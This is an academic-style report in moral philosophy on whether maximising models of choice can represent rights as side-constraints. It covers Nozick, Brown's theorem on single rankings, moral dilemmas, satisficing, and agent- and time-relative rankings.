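# Representing Rights and Side-Constraints in Maximising Models of Choice

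## Side-constraints, rights and the idea of a maximising model

In moral and political philosophy, a side-constraint is a limit on what a person may do that holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches of the same kind. Many people think of rights this way. On this view, your right to life forbids others to kill you even when killing you would save more people. A maximising model is a formal description of choice that ranks the options from worst to best, and the chooser takes, or morality permits, whichever option ranks highest. Economists, decision theorists, logicians and linguists all use such models, sometimes to describe people or theories that accept side-constraints. Whether the models can do this accurately depends on the theory being modelled and on what counts as accuracy.

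*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) uses one case to separate two ways of taking rights seriously. Someone else will kill two innocent people, and you can prevent this only by killing a third innocent person yourself. All three potential victims are strangers to you.

### Rights as goals and rights as side-constraints

The two ways go back to Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state that protects people's rights and does nothing more. Nozick drew the contrast while discussing an even smaller state, which protects only those who pay for protection. Its supporters look inconsistent because they object that taxing some people to protect others violates the taxpayers' rights, yet they leave the rights of everyone who cannot pay unprotected. Nozick replied that this charge assumes that a moral concern can only be a goal, a state of affairs to bring about.

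If rights work as a goal, the right act is the one that minimises violations, with grave ones counting for more, no matter who commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". It keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces happiness with the non-violation of rights as the thing to be maximised. In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Punishing someone you know to be innocent would help to calm the mob and reduce the total of violations, so a utilitarian of rights has to approve of the punishment.

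If rights are instead side-constraints, they limit the acts by which anyone may pursue a goal, whatever the goal is. Nozick stated this structure as a rule: among the acts open to you that do not violate constraints C, act so as to maximise goal G. He did not claim that there is any goal people must pursue. The two views give opposite answers when applied to the case.

| What you do | Rights you violate | Rights the other killer violates | Total | Utilitarianism of rights | Side-constraint view |
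|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the one | 1 | 0 | 1 | Required | Forbidden |
| Refrain | 0 | 2 | 2 | Forbidden | Required |

The disagreement does not depend on how much weight each view gives to rights. Even if the goal of minimising violations had lexical priority, so that happiness and everything else counted only to break ties, the utilitarian of rights would still kill the one, because one violation is fewer than two. Giving the goal more weight only strengthens the case for killing. Nozick doubted that people rank rights so high in any case, since most of us would prefer a desirable society in which our rights are sometimes violated to surviving alone on a desert island.

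Nozick also asked the obvious question about side-constraints: if violations matter so much, how can it be rational to refuse to commit one when committing it would prevent several? His answer starts from Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person suffers and benefits. When you kill the one to save the two, one person is harmed for the benefit of others, and there is no larger social being that undergoes the loss for its own later good. Nozick pointed out that Kant told us never to use people merely as means, rather than to minimise their use as means.

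This answer is incomplete. The two people you leave to die are also separate persons, each with only one life, so the separateness of persons does not by itself settle the case. Nozick also needs the claim that using someone differs morally from failing to stop others from being killed. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) defends side-constraints but concedes that Nozick gave no sustained justification for them. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) calls his discussion brilliant but faults it for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Still, whether a model can represent side-constraints does not depend on whether anyone has justified them. People believe in side-constraints, so a model of their choices or their moral language has to deal with them.

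### Absolute constraints, outweighable constraints and prerogatives

Believers in side-constraints disagree about whether a constraint still holds when enough is at stake. If killing one person would stop someone else from killing a million, an absolute constraint still forbids it, because no amount of good can outweigh the constraint. An outweighable constraint would give way if the stakes were high enough. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, calls such constraints "moderate" and gives the example of a surgeon who may not kill one patient to save two, although killing an innocent person to save very many might be permissible. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a version in which the prohibition holds up to a threshold. Brink is wary of exact thresholds, arguing that there is no more reason to expect a precise number at which the constraint lapses than a precise number of grains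 that makes a heap. Anyone who uses a number to represent the constraint in a model will have to take a position on whether the threshold is exact.

Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints are absolute, but his argument leans towards saying that they are. If someone lends you a tool on condition that you do not use it in a certain way unless the gain is large enough, Nozick observed, it is still a tool even with regard to that condition. It stops being a tool in that respect only if nothing can override the limit. By the same reasoning, a person whom others may sacrifice for a large enough gain remains, to that extent, a means. A defender of outweighable constraints therefore needs either a different rationale or a weaker reading of Nozick's.

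Prerogatives are a separate departure from the idea that people must always do what is best. They permit people to do less. If you could stop the second killer only by losing both your legs, many people would hold that you may keep your legs, and also that you may give them up. A constraint forbids bringing about a better outcome, whereas a prerogative permits it without requiring it. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights*, which takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, argues that anyone who accepts prerogatives should accept constraints too. It holds that the rationale for letting people decline to sacrifice themselves is not satisfied if others may suppress that choice whenever the overall good would benefit. A theory could accept prerogatives without accepting this argument. Constraints and prerogatives also cause different problems for a maximising model, since a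 constraint can make the act with the best outcome wrong, while a prerogative can make several acts permissible although their outcomes are not equally good.

### How one person's right gives another a duty

This report has so far used "right" and "constraint" almost interchangeably, but the kind of right that corresponds to a constraint is a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights defines claims in terms of duties, so that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to wages, for example, means that the employer has a duty to the employee to pay them. Brink notes that rights can also be permissions, authorities and immunities, but these don't correspond to constraints.

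The duty in this definition is directed, meaning that it is owed to a particular person. In the case, the one has a claim against you, so you owe it to that person not to kill them. The two have the same sort of claim against the other killer, but on the side-constraint view they have no claim that you save them by killing somebody else. Saying only that killing the one is wrong, or only ranking killing below refraining, leaves out to whom you owe the duty.

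### Building a maximising model

An agent chooses from a menu of alternatives. In the case, the menu has two members, killing (*k*) and refraining (*r*). Brown identifies an alternative with its outcome, and takes the outcome to be the entire world that would result. If you kill someone, that fact is part of the resulting world, so a ranking of outcomes can take account of it.

A ranking is a relation, "at least as good as", between alternatives. Rankings here are complete (of any two alternatives, at least one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*), except where a theory calls for something weaker. A maximising model selects from each menu *A* the alternatives that are at least as good as everything on it:

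top(*A*) = {*x* in *A* : *x* is at least as good as *y*, for every *y* in *A*}

If two alternatives tie for the highest place, the model selects both.

A utility function represents a ranking by giving each alternative a number, *u*(*x*), such that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* is at least as good as *y*. Any ranking of finitely many alternatives can be represented this way, by numbering them from worst to best and giving ties the same number. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. For the utilitarian of rights, we can set *u*(*k*) = −1 and *u*(*r*) = −2 to count violations, but 100 and 7 would represent the same ranking.

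"Utility" in this sense need not mean happiness or self-interest. Brown compares the word to "string" in string theory, an everyday word that theorists have given a purely theoretical meaning. Nozick (1968), in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, made the point using Aristotle's question of whether there is one thing for the sake of which we do everything. Utility theory shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, the person can be represented as maximising the expected value of some function. This does not make utility the answer to Aristotle's question, because the function summarises the person's preferences, which may concern promises, rights or other people's welfare as easily as the person's own comfort.

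The model represents a moral theory as a rightness function, which assigns to each agent and menu the set of permitted alternatives. In the case, R<sub>you</sub>({*k*, *r*}) is the set of alternatives that a theory permits you to choose. This set is {*k*} for the utilitarianism of rights and {*r*} for the side-constraint view. A theory fits a maximising model built on a single ranking when its rightness function equals top(*A*) for every agent and every menu *A*.

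That last condition is demanding. For one agent facing one menu, a ranking can easily match any verdict that permits at least one option. Ranking *r* above *k*, for example, reproduces the side-constraint view. It is harder to find a ranking that also gives the right answers for the other killer, for a bystander, and for you when more alternatives are added to the menu. Brown has proved exactly which rightness functions allow such a ranking.

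In the 1968 essay Nozick had already seen that a match between a theory's verdicts and those of a maximising model might prove little. For any theory, however complicated, one can define a function that gives 1 to every act the theory permits and 0 to every act it forbids. Anyone who maximises this function acts as the theory permits, provided that at least one permitted act is available. Nozick called such functions "gimmicky", since they contain only the theory's verdicts. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a less trivial device. Each person's goal could distinguish between "my violating rights" and someone else's doing so, and give the first infinite negative weight, so that no number of killings by others could outweigh a killing by me. Nozick also pointed to a technique in applied mathematics that replaces a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones by adding penalties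 for breaking the constraint. He thought that a careful definition of side-constraint views should not let such tricks turn them into goal-based views. Later defenders of maximising models have treated much the same devices as serious proposals.

### Three standards of faithfulness

Whether a gimmick is good enough depends on what the modeller needs to preserve, and there are at least three candidates.

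The least demanding standard is agreement in verdicts. A model meets it when it permits exactly the acts that the theory permits in every situation, which makes the two deontically equivalent. Brown uses only this standard. He defines consequentialism as the view that, in every situation, the right acts are exactly those with the best outcomes, without requiring that they be right *because* their outcomes are best. He chose this thin definition deliberately, to make it as easy as possible to recast other theories in consequentialist form.

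A second standard concerns the reasons behind a verdict. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes the philosopher Douglas Portmore's observation that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist could agree about which acts are permissible and still disagree about why. In the killing case, a model that ranks refraining above killing gives a believer in side-constraints the right verdict, but the only explanation it offers is that refraining ranks higher. Nozick argues instead that the victim is a separate person whom you may not use for others' benefit, and Frances Kamm appeals to the inviolability of persons. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who built decision-theoretic models of duty-based and virtue-based ethics, conceded that their models "either misrepresent or make opaque" the justifications available to the agents they describe.

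The remaining standard concerns moral categories, because moral theories sort acts more finely than into permitted and forbidden. Schroeder's example is the "better-but-wrong" act, which a constraint forbids although its outcome is better than that of some permissible alternative. Robin Hood's thefts may be acts of this kind, and so may killing the one to save the two. A single ranking that places such an act just below the permissible ones makes it look like giving slightly too little to charity, which seems a different sort of wrong. Brink gives an example of a permissible act that leaves obligations behind. Your companion on a hunting trip has been shot, and the only telephone nearby is in a stranger's empty cabin. You may break in to call for help, but you owe the owner an explanation, an apology and payment for any damage. A model that records only that the break-in was permissible omits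 these obligations.

A model can meet one of these standards and miss another. A modeller who uses two separate rankings, one for the goodness of outcomes and one for compliance with constraints, could identify acts that are wrong despite having better outcomes, but still have no account of why the constraints hold. Not every use of a model requires all three standards. An economist who wants to predict what a conscientious buyer will refuse to purchase may need only verdicts. A philosopher who concludes from matching verdicts that believers in side-constraints were maximising the good all along also needs, at the least, an argument that only verdicts matter in a moral theory.

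The question is therefore which theories with side-constraints have a maximising model that matches their verdicts, under what conditions, and how much of the theories' reasons and categories such a model leaves out. It arises for economists and decision theorists because they commonly represent a chooser by a utility function, and some choosers will not trade rights against other goods. It also arises for deontic logicians, who study inference with words such as "ought" and "may", and for linguists who study what those words mean. Both groups often explain "ought" by a ranking of possible worlds, and that ranking has to work for speakers whether or not they believe in side-constraints.

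## Which moral theories can be written as one ranking

Brown proved that a maximising model built on a single ranking can match a moral theory's verdicts in every situation if and only if the theory meets three conditions. Theories with side-constraints typically break at least one of them.

### The theorem and its three conditions

A choice situation pairs an agent *i* with a menu *A*, which can be any finite, non-empty set of possible worlds. The set of permitted worlds, R<sub>i</sub>(*A*), may be empty. Brown sets uncertainty aside by asking which choice is right given what would actually result, whether or not the agent could know it.

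The theorem states that a rightness function maximises exactly one complete ranking of worlds, in the sense of always equalling top(*A*), if and only if it satisfies these conditions for all agents *i* and *j*, all menus *A* and *B*, and all worlds *x* and *y*:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | R<sub>i</sub>(*A*) = R<sub>j</sub>(*A*) | Any two agents who face the same menu may choose the same worlds. |
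| No moral dilemmas | R<sub>i</sub>(*A*) ≠ ∅ | The theory permits at least one world on every menu. |
| Dominance | If *x* and *y* are in both *A* and *B*, *x* ∈ R<sub>i</sub>(*A*) and *y* ∉ R<sub>i</sub>(*A*), then *y* ∉ R<sub>i</sub>(*B*) | If the theory permits *x* and forbids *y* on one menu, it forbids *y* on every menu that includes *x*. |

A theory that matches at least one complete ranking matches exactly one. Any two different complete rankings disagree about some pair of worlds, so that *x* is at least as good as *y* on one ranking but not on the other. A theory that matched both rankings would have to both permit and forbid *x* on the menu {*x*, *y*}, which is impossible.

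A theory that maximises a complete ranking meets the conditions. The definition of top(*A*) does not refer to the agent, so everyone gets the same verdicts. A finite menu always has a highest-ranked member, so there are no dilemmas. And if *x* and *y* are both on a menu and only *x* is at the top, then *x* ranks above *y*, so *y* cannot be at the top of any menu that includes *x*.

### How the conditions produce a ranking

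The harder part is to construct a ranking from the three conditions. For any agent, define *x* as at least as good as *y* when the theory permits that agent to choose *x* from the menu {*x*, *y*}. This relation is complete because the theory must permit at least one of the two.

The ranking also has to be transitive. Suppose it is not. Then there are three worlds, *x*, *y* and *z*, such that *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, but *x* is not at least as good as *z*. A contradiction follows in four steps.

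1. Since *x* is not at least as good as *z*, the theory forbids *x* on the menu {*x*, *z*}. It must permit something there, so it permits *z*. By dominance it forbids *x* on every menu that includes *z*, and so on {*x*, *y*, *z*}.
2. If the theory permitted *y* on {*x*, *y*, *z*}, it would permit *y* and forbid *x* on the same menu. By dominance it would then forbid *x* on {*x*, *y*}. But *x* is at least as good as *y*, which means that the theory permits *x* on {*x*, *y*}. So it forbids *y* on the larger menu.
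3. If the theory permitted *z* on {*x*, *y*, *z*}, where it forbids *y*, it would have to forbid *y* on {*y*, *z*}. But *y* is at least as good as *z*, so the theory permits *y* there. So it forbids *z* on the larger menu too.
4. The theory now forbids everything on {*x*, *y*, *z*}. That is a moral dilemma, which the second condition rules out.

The ranking comes only from choices between two worlds, so we still have to check that it gives the right answer on larger menus. Suppose the theory permits *x* on a menu *A* that also contains *y*. Then *x* is at least as good as *y*, because otherwise the theory would permit *y* and forbid *x* on {*x*, *y*}, and by dominance it would also forbid *x* on *A*. Now suppose the theory forbids *x* on *A*. It must permit some other world *y* on *A*, and by dominance it forbids *x* on {*x*, *y*}. So *x* is not at least as good as *y* and is not at the top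 of *A*. The permitted worlds are therefore exactly the highest-ranked ones for this agent, and agent neutrality extends the result to all other agents.

Economists use similar reasoning to infer a consumer's ranking of goods from what the consumer buys. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, point out that a rightness function is formally a choice function, which records what someone chooses from each menu, so results from decision theory carry over to moral theories. But a standard choice function always selects something, while a moral theory might forbid every alternative, so the condition against dilemmas is a real restriction on moral theories.

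### Constraints and agent neutrality

A constraint against killing one person to stop others from killing two does not by itself break agent neutrality. Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory* explains why with a case in which Mary can prevent Sally and Tim from each committing a murder only by committing one herself. A single ranking can place the world where Mary refrains above the world where she murders. If Sally is instead the one who could murder to prevent murders by Mary and Tim, the same ranking can place the world where Sally refrains above the world where she murders. The two comparisons cannot conflict because they involve four different worlds.

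Nair sketches values that would support such a ranking. A person refrains from murder with clean hands if they would have refrained even if nobody had intervened and other important goods had been at stake. If clean-handed refraining is valuable enough, the world where Mary refrains could be better despite the extra murder. This may be hard to believe, but it violates no formal requirement on a ranking.

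The conflict appears when two agents face the same menu. In world *p* you violate someone's right and the other killer violates none. In world *q* the roles are reversed. The side-constraint view requires each of you to avoid your own violation, so R<sub>you</sub>({*p*, *q*}) = {*q*} and R<sub>other</sub>({*p*, *q*}) = {*p*}. If a ranking places *p* above *q*, the model requires you to violate a right, and if it places *q* above *p*, the other killer must do so. If the two worlds tie, each of you may violate a right.

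A theory that tells each person to minimise their own violations breaks only this one condition, because each person's verdicts, taken separately, come from an ordinary ranking. Agent-relative rankings would therefore remove the conflict, although Brown objects that people would then not all be maximising the same thing. Howard argues instead, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, that a theory using only agent-neutral value is logically consistent with constraints.

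Nair accepts that the argument about *p* and *q* shows that constraints do not fit a single ranking, but thinks it does not establish the more paradoxical claim that doing what is best can be wrong. If the worlds tie, the model's only error is that it permits too much. There is no single best outcome for the constraint to forbid, and the constraint does not require anyone to choose a worse outcome.

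The argument also depends on which menus count. Brown includes every pairing of an agent with a finite set of worlds, even though nobody could ever choose, say, a world in which they never existed. He concedes that if only realistic menus counted, the worlds available to one agent might never be available to another, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out.

### Satisficing and dominance

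A satisficing theory permits any alternative that is good enough. Brown invents a simple example, satisficing utilitarianism, which permits a world if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times the total in every alternative. He compares two menus that differ in one alternative.

| World | Total well-being | First menu (cut-off 96) | Second menu (cut-off 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*<sub>1</sub> | 100 | Permitted | Permitted |
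| *w*<sub>2</sub> | 80 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| *w*<sub>3</sub> | 120 | Permitted | Not available |
| *w*<sub>4</sub> | 60 | Not available | Forbidden |

On the first menu the theory permits *w*<sub>1</sub> and forbids *w*<sub>2</sub>. Dominance then requires it to forbid *w*<sub>2</sub> wherever *w*<sub>1</sub> is available, but on the second menu it permits both. No single ranking can explain both menus, because it would have to place *w*<sub>1</sub> above *w*<sub>2</sub> for the first and rank them equally for the second.

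Brown uses "the good" as a name for the one thing, if there is one, that people ought to maximise, much as chemists once used "phlogiston" for whatever burning bodies release. The satisficer's verdicts do not maximise any one ranking, so on this definition the satisficer believes that there is no such thing as the good. Satisficers therefore disagree with ordinary utilitarians about more than how much good people must do. They can still call *w*<sub>1</sub> better than *w*<sub>2</sub>, but in another sense of "better".

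Two further theories break dominance. Self-other utilitarianism, which the philosopher Ted Sider proposed, lets people sacrifice their own well-being in cases where utilitarianism would not. It permits a world if either the total well-being of everyone, or the total of everyone except the agent, is at least as high there as in every alternative. Brown constructed the other theory, Paretian utilitarianism, for someone who thinks that comparisons between different people's well-being are meaningless, and he thinks it is close to views some economists hold. It forbids a world only if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. In the table, the first number in each pair is the agent's well-being and the second is another person's.

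| | Self-other utilitarianism | Paretian utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| *w*<sub>1</sub> | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| *w*<sub>2</sub> | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| *w*<sub>3</sub> | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Permitted when all three are available | *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> |
| Permitted when only *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> are available | *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> | *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> |

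Under both theories, *w*<sub>3</sub> becomes permissible once *w*<sub>1</sub> is no longer available. For the self-other utilitarian, *w*<sub>3</sub> then ties with *w*<sub>2</sub> for the highest total. For the Paretian, *w*<sub>1</sub> was the only alternative that beat *w*<sub>3</sub>.

Allowing the ranking to be intransitive would not solve the general problem. Dietrich and List show that some reasonable rules, such as the etiquette rule against taking the biggest slice of cake, do not fit any fixed relation between the options, transitive or not, unless the modeller redescribes the options.

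### Absolute constraints that collide

Brown's example of a theory with dilemmas absolutely forbids violating any right, but the rights it recognises sometimes conflict. When every alternative violates some right, the theory forbids them all, so R<sub>i</sub>(*A*) is empty.

In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen discusses a case from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne that works this way if breaking a promise is always wrong. David promised to call his wife at exactly five o'clock and, forgetting this, also promised to call a friend at the same time. Whether he calls his wife, his friend or neither, he breaks a promise.

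Some theories with absolute constraints avoid this problem. If the constraints only forbid acts such as killing and lying, and people can always avoid all of those acts at once, the constraints never conflict. They can conflict when the theory also requires people to do things, such as keep promises.

David's case also shows where a familiar method fails. Brown quotes the philosopher James Dreier's suggestion that a consequentialist can represent an absolute ban on promise-breaking by giving broken promises a negative weight with lexical priority over everything else. This gives the absolutist's verdict as long as David can keep all his promises. When he can't, some option still ranks highest. Calling either his wife or his friend breaks one promise and calling neither breaks two, so the model permits either call as long as nothing else separates them, whereas the absolutist forbids both.

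One response is to deny that dilemmas exist. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, warns against confusing them with cases in which a person cannot tell what is right, or in which every option violates some obligation. If David's promise to his wife outweighs his promise to his friend, he does nothing wrong by calling his wife and breaking the other promise. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, and sees their exclusion as an advantage of consequentialism. Denying dilemmas does not help someone who wants to model what absolutists believe, since some absolutists accept dilemmas.

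### Incomplete rankings

The theorem concerns complete rankings, and incomplete ones appear to allow dilemmas. If David's two calls are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so top(*A*) is empty. In *The Asymmetry Argument*, Peterson (2008) uses incompleteness this way to defend the claim that every moral theory can be consequentialised. Peterson adds that a circular ranking would also produce dilemmas, because every act would have a better alternative.

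Brown replies that this misreads what it is to maximise. The set top(*A*) contains the greatest members of a menu, those at least as good as every member. A maximal member only has to meet a weaker standard, that nothing on the menu is better than it:

max(*A*) = {*x* in *A* : no *y* in *A* is better than *x*}

The set of greatest worlds and the set of maximal worlds are the same if the ranking is complete, but they can differ if it is incomplete. For example, if the only two available worlds are incomparable, both are maximal and neither is greatest.

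Brown uses an example to argue that maximal members, the alternatives that nothing else on the menu surpasses, are the ones that matter. Suppose you promise to show someone one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain, an unsurpassed one, and take them to Salisbury Cathedral. If they later learn of a more impressive sight, they can complain. But if Stonehenge and the cathedral are incomparable, they can't complain about missing Stonehenge, because it is not more impressive. An unsurpassed alternative is among the best, and any view that tells people to maximise the good must at least permit them to choose one of the best alternatives. Every finite menu has a maximal member, so dilemmas still cannot arise.

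This is a good argument about the meaning of "maximise", but one can still use greatest members as a formal rule to reproduce an absolutist's verdicts, though the resulting model forbids alternatives that nothing on the menu surpasses. An infinite menu can also make every option forbidden. If God offers to make total well-being equal to any number you name, you could always have named a higher one, so even utilitarianism forbids every choice. But David has only three options, and most supposed dilemmas also have finitely many.

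Incomplete rankings work better for satisficing. One such ranking places a world above another only when the other has less than 0.8 times its well-being, and leaves all other pairs incomparable. The maximal members of each menu are then exactly the worlds that satisficing utilitarianism permits. Brown rejects this solution because the ranking is not unique. Two worlds with the same well-being could count as equal or as incomparable without changing any verdict. He proves that if a theory maximised exactly one ranking in this sense, no two different worlds could be equally good. Uniqueness matters to him because he is asking whether there is one thing that people ought to maximise. A modeller who only wants matching verdicts can use any of these rankings.

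### Other ways to represent dilemmas

Suikkanen uses a looser definition of consequentialism, on which each option's moral status must depend on how the options' outcomes rank, but the theory need not require choosing the top-ranked option. This definition allows at least five ways to represent dilemmas. None of them contradicts Brown's theorem, because each changes the ranking, the rule for choosing from it, or the set of available options.

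One of the five uses incomparability and forbids unranked options. Suikkanen objects that this creates dilemmas where there should be none. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon then threatens to give her twenty years of excruciating pain if you go. If keeping promises and preventing harm are incomparable values, you face a dilemma, although plainly you should stay away.

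A modeller could instead permit only options whose value exceeds a threshold, so that a dilemma arises when every option falls short. But imagine you are holding down a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you keep pressing, five billion people will die. Both options may fall below the threshold, yet most people would say you must let go.

Another strategy uses two rankings and permits only options that come first on both. If the rankings track what is good for different people, almost every choice becomes a dilemma, since even choosing one brand of soap over another is worse for somebody. One can also let the ranking depend on what the agent actually does, so that whichever option the agent takes, the other becomes better. A theory that counts only the preferences of actual people can produce this result when a couple decides whether to have a child, because that decision,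 unlike David's phone calls, affects who exists and therefore whose preferences count.

The remaining strategy adds impossible acts to the menu. If calling both people at five o'clock counts as one of David's options, it has the best outcome, and everything he can do ranks below it. Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that this solves the problem and that the rival approaches are inadequate. Suikkanen objects that almost any situation has some impossible act with a better outcome, so the menu must include only certain impossible acts. It could include only those that are impossible through the agent's own fault. That would cover David's careless promises, but not the case of a mother whose captors force her to choose which of her children will die.

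Suikkanen concludes that every strategy can be adjusted so that it treats as dilemmas exactly the cases that common sense does, but that there is little reason to make the adjustments except that they give those verdicts. This matters a great deal if the model is supposed to explain why a case is a dilemma, but much less if it only has to record which cases are.

### A more generous result

In *Act and value* (1991), published twenty years before Brown's paper, Oddie and Milne proved a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. As Nair reports it, they assume finitely many agents and times, and finitely many acts for each agent at a given world and time. Each act has a finite set of possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. The value of an act is its expected value, the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They prove that for any verdicts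 about what agents may or must do at a world and time, some assignment of values to outcomes gives the right acts the highest expected value. If so, one ranking of outcomes can accommodate constraints.

The result cannot extend to theories that forbid every act, because one of finitely many acts always has the highest expected value. It accommodates more constraints than Brown's does, chiefly because the two differ on what counts as a choice. Brown's argument needs two agents who can each choose between the same two worlds, *p* and *q*. Nair reads Oddie and Milne as denying that anyone genuinely acts in such a case. Nair finds this implausible, but Brown himself recognised that if they are right, agent neutrality no longer excludes constraints.

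The theorem also assumes very little about value. Nair points out that it would apply equally well to a theory that tells people to do whatever has the *worst* expected value, because "worse than" has the same formal properties as "better than". Nobody would take this as evidence that people should do what is worst. The theorem guarantees an ordering that matches a theory's verdicts, but not that the ordering ranks outcomes by how good they are.

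Nair constructs a case in which it could not. Two strangers, A and B, have each hired three assassins to kill three innocent people. They sit in separate rooms, each with a button, and the number of assassins called off depends on who presses their button. The table gives the number of murders each would be responsible for.

| | B does not press | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not press** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 0 |
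| **A presses** | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, if A presses, A is responsible for one fewer murder and B for two more. A's choice is therefore like choosing whether to kill one person to prevent two killings, and the side-constraint view requires A to press. By the same reasoning, it requires B to press. A single ranking can give these verdicts only if it places the outcome where both press at the top and the outcome where neither presses at the bottom.

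Yet both A and B ought to prefer that neither presses, since each would then be responsible for one murder instead of two. Nair adds a principle, Unanimity, on which one outcome is better than another if every agent ought to prefer it. This goes beyond the formal assumptions of the two theorems, but it is hard to reject, and it rules out the ranking that the constraint requires. One can still use that ranking to predict that A and B will press, but anyone who claims that they bring about the best outcome by pressing has to explain why four murders are better than two.

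## Rankings that change with the agent and the time

A single ranking fails when two agents face the same menu and each must avoid committing a violation themselves. The standard solution is to give each agent a separate ranking, in which that agent's own violations count as far worse than anyone else's. Under this theory, each agent must still bring about the best available outcome, but which outcome is best depends on who is choosing.

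### A separate ranking for each agent

Suppose that a killing counts −10 in the killer's own ranking and −1 in everybody else's. The one-against-two case then has these values:

| Outcome | Your ranking | The other killer's ranking | A bystander's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| You kill the one | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| You refrain and the other killer kills two | −2 | −20 | −2 |

You are the one choosing, and your ranking puts refraining first, as the side-constraint view requires. The repair also works for worlds *p* and *q*, where you commit the only violation in *p* and the other killer commits the only violation in *q*. You assign −10 to *p* and −1 to *q*, and the other killer assigns the reverse, so each of you must avoid your own violation.

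The weight of 10 represents a constraint that can be outweighed. You may kill one person to stop ten killings by others, because the two outcomes tie, and you must do so to stop eleven. For an absolute constraint, the modeller gives your own killings lexical priority, so killings by others matter only when comparing outcomes in which you kill the same number of people.

Howard uses a case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder to show why a single ranking is hard to keep. Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing only by killing someone themselves. Write H for the outcome in which only Hans kills, J&F for the one in which Jens and Franz both kill, and so on. If the ranking is the same for everyone and an extra killing always makes an outcome worse, a contradiction follows:

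1. Hans must not kill, so J&F is better than H. H is better than H&F, which adds a killing. So J&F is better than H&F.
2. Jens must not kill, so H&F is better than J. J is better than J&F. So H&F is better than J&F.

If we use Nair's value of clean-handed refraining to avoid this result, we have to deny that an extra killing always makes things worse. With separate rankings, we can avoid the result and still accept that claim, because step 1 describes Hans's ranking and step 2 describes Jens's.

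The repair seems to have the odd consequence that a bystander should hope you do wrong, since in the table the bystander ranks your killing the one above your refraining. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) rejects the view that you must prefer to keep the constraint while bystanders should prefer that you break it. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a post introducing a paper on the same problem, distinguishes "quiet" from "robust" deontology. Roughly, quiet constraints govern what people do but not what they should hope for, while robust constraints govern both. An agent-relative ranking is robust for the agent and quiet for everyone else. A modeller who uses rankings only to derive verdicts can ignore the issue, since the verdict on your act does not depend on the bystander's ranking. But a modeller who reads the rankings as what people ought to prefer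 has to defend the claim that the bystander should hope you break the constraint.

### Killing one now to avoid killing more later

Under an agent-relative ranking, you should minimise your own violations. Many believers in side-constraints think this is the wrong answer when all the violations are yours. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that the usual appeal to agent-relativity explains why you may not kill one person to stop others from killing five, but gives no guidance on whether you may kill one to stop yourself from killing five. Johnson rejects the view that you may violate a constraint to minimise your own violations, and proposes constraints that are relative to both the agent and the time.

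In a model, this means your ranking also changes from one moment to the next. Suppose each killing you commit now counts −100, each killing you commit at another time −10, and each killing by someone else −1. The table compares this ranking with the simpler one. In each cell, the first number is the value of killing one person now and the second is the value of refraining.

| If you do not kill one person now | Agent-relative ranking | Agent- and time-relative ranking |
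|---|---|---|
| Someone else will kill two | −10, −2: refrain | −100, −2: refrain |
| You will kill two tomorrow | −10, −20: kill | −100, −20: refrain |
| Two people will die of poison you gave them yesterday | −10, −20: kill | −100, −20: refrain |
| You will be killing two now in another way | −10, −20: kill | −100, −200: kill |

The poison case resembles one that Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A doctor has caused organ failure in five patients and can save them only by killing a healthy patient for the organs. If the five die, the doctor will have killed them. Thomson nevertheless concluded that the doctor has no more right to kill the healthy patient than any other doctor has, because the choice at that moment is between killing one and letting five die.

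The time-relative ranking gives the same result, provided that the modeller dates a killing by when the killer acts. If the modeller dated it by when the victim dies, and the two poisoned people were about to die, refraining would count as two present killings and score −200, so the ranking would require you to kill the one.

Kamm's other cases show that letting the ranking vary with the agent and the time is still not enough. The driver of a runaway trolley is about to run over five people, and can stop it only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path. Kamm supposes that taking both hands off the controls would count as killing the five, so the driver kills somebody at that moment either way. The ranking places one present killing above five, so it favours toppling the man. Kamm thinks that toppling him is wrong, and that drivers may not do just anything to reduce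 the number of people they kill.

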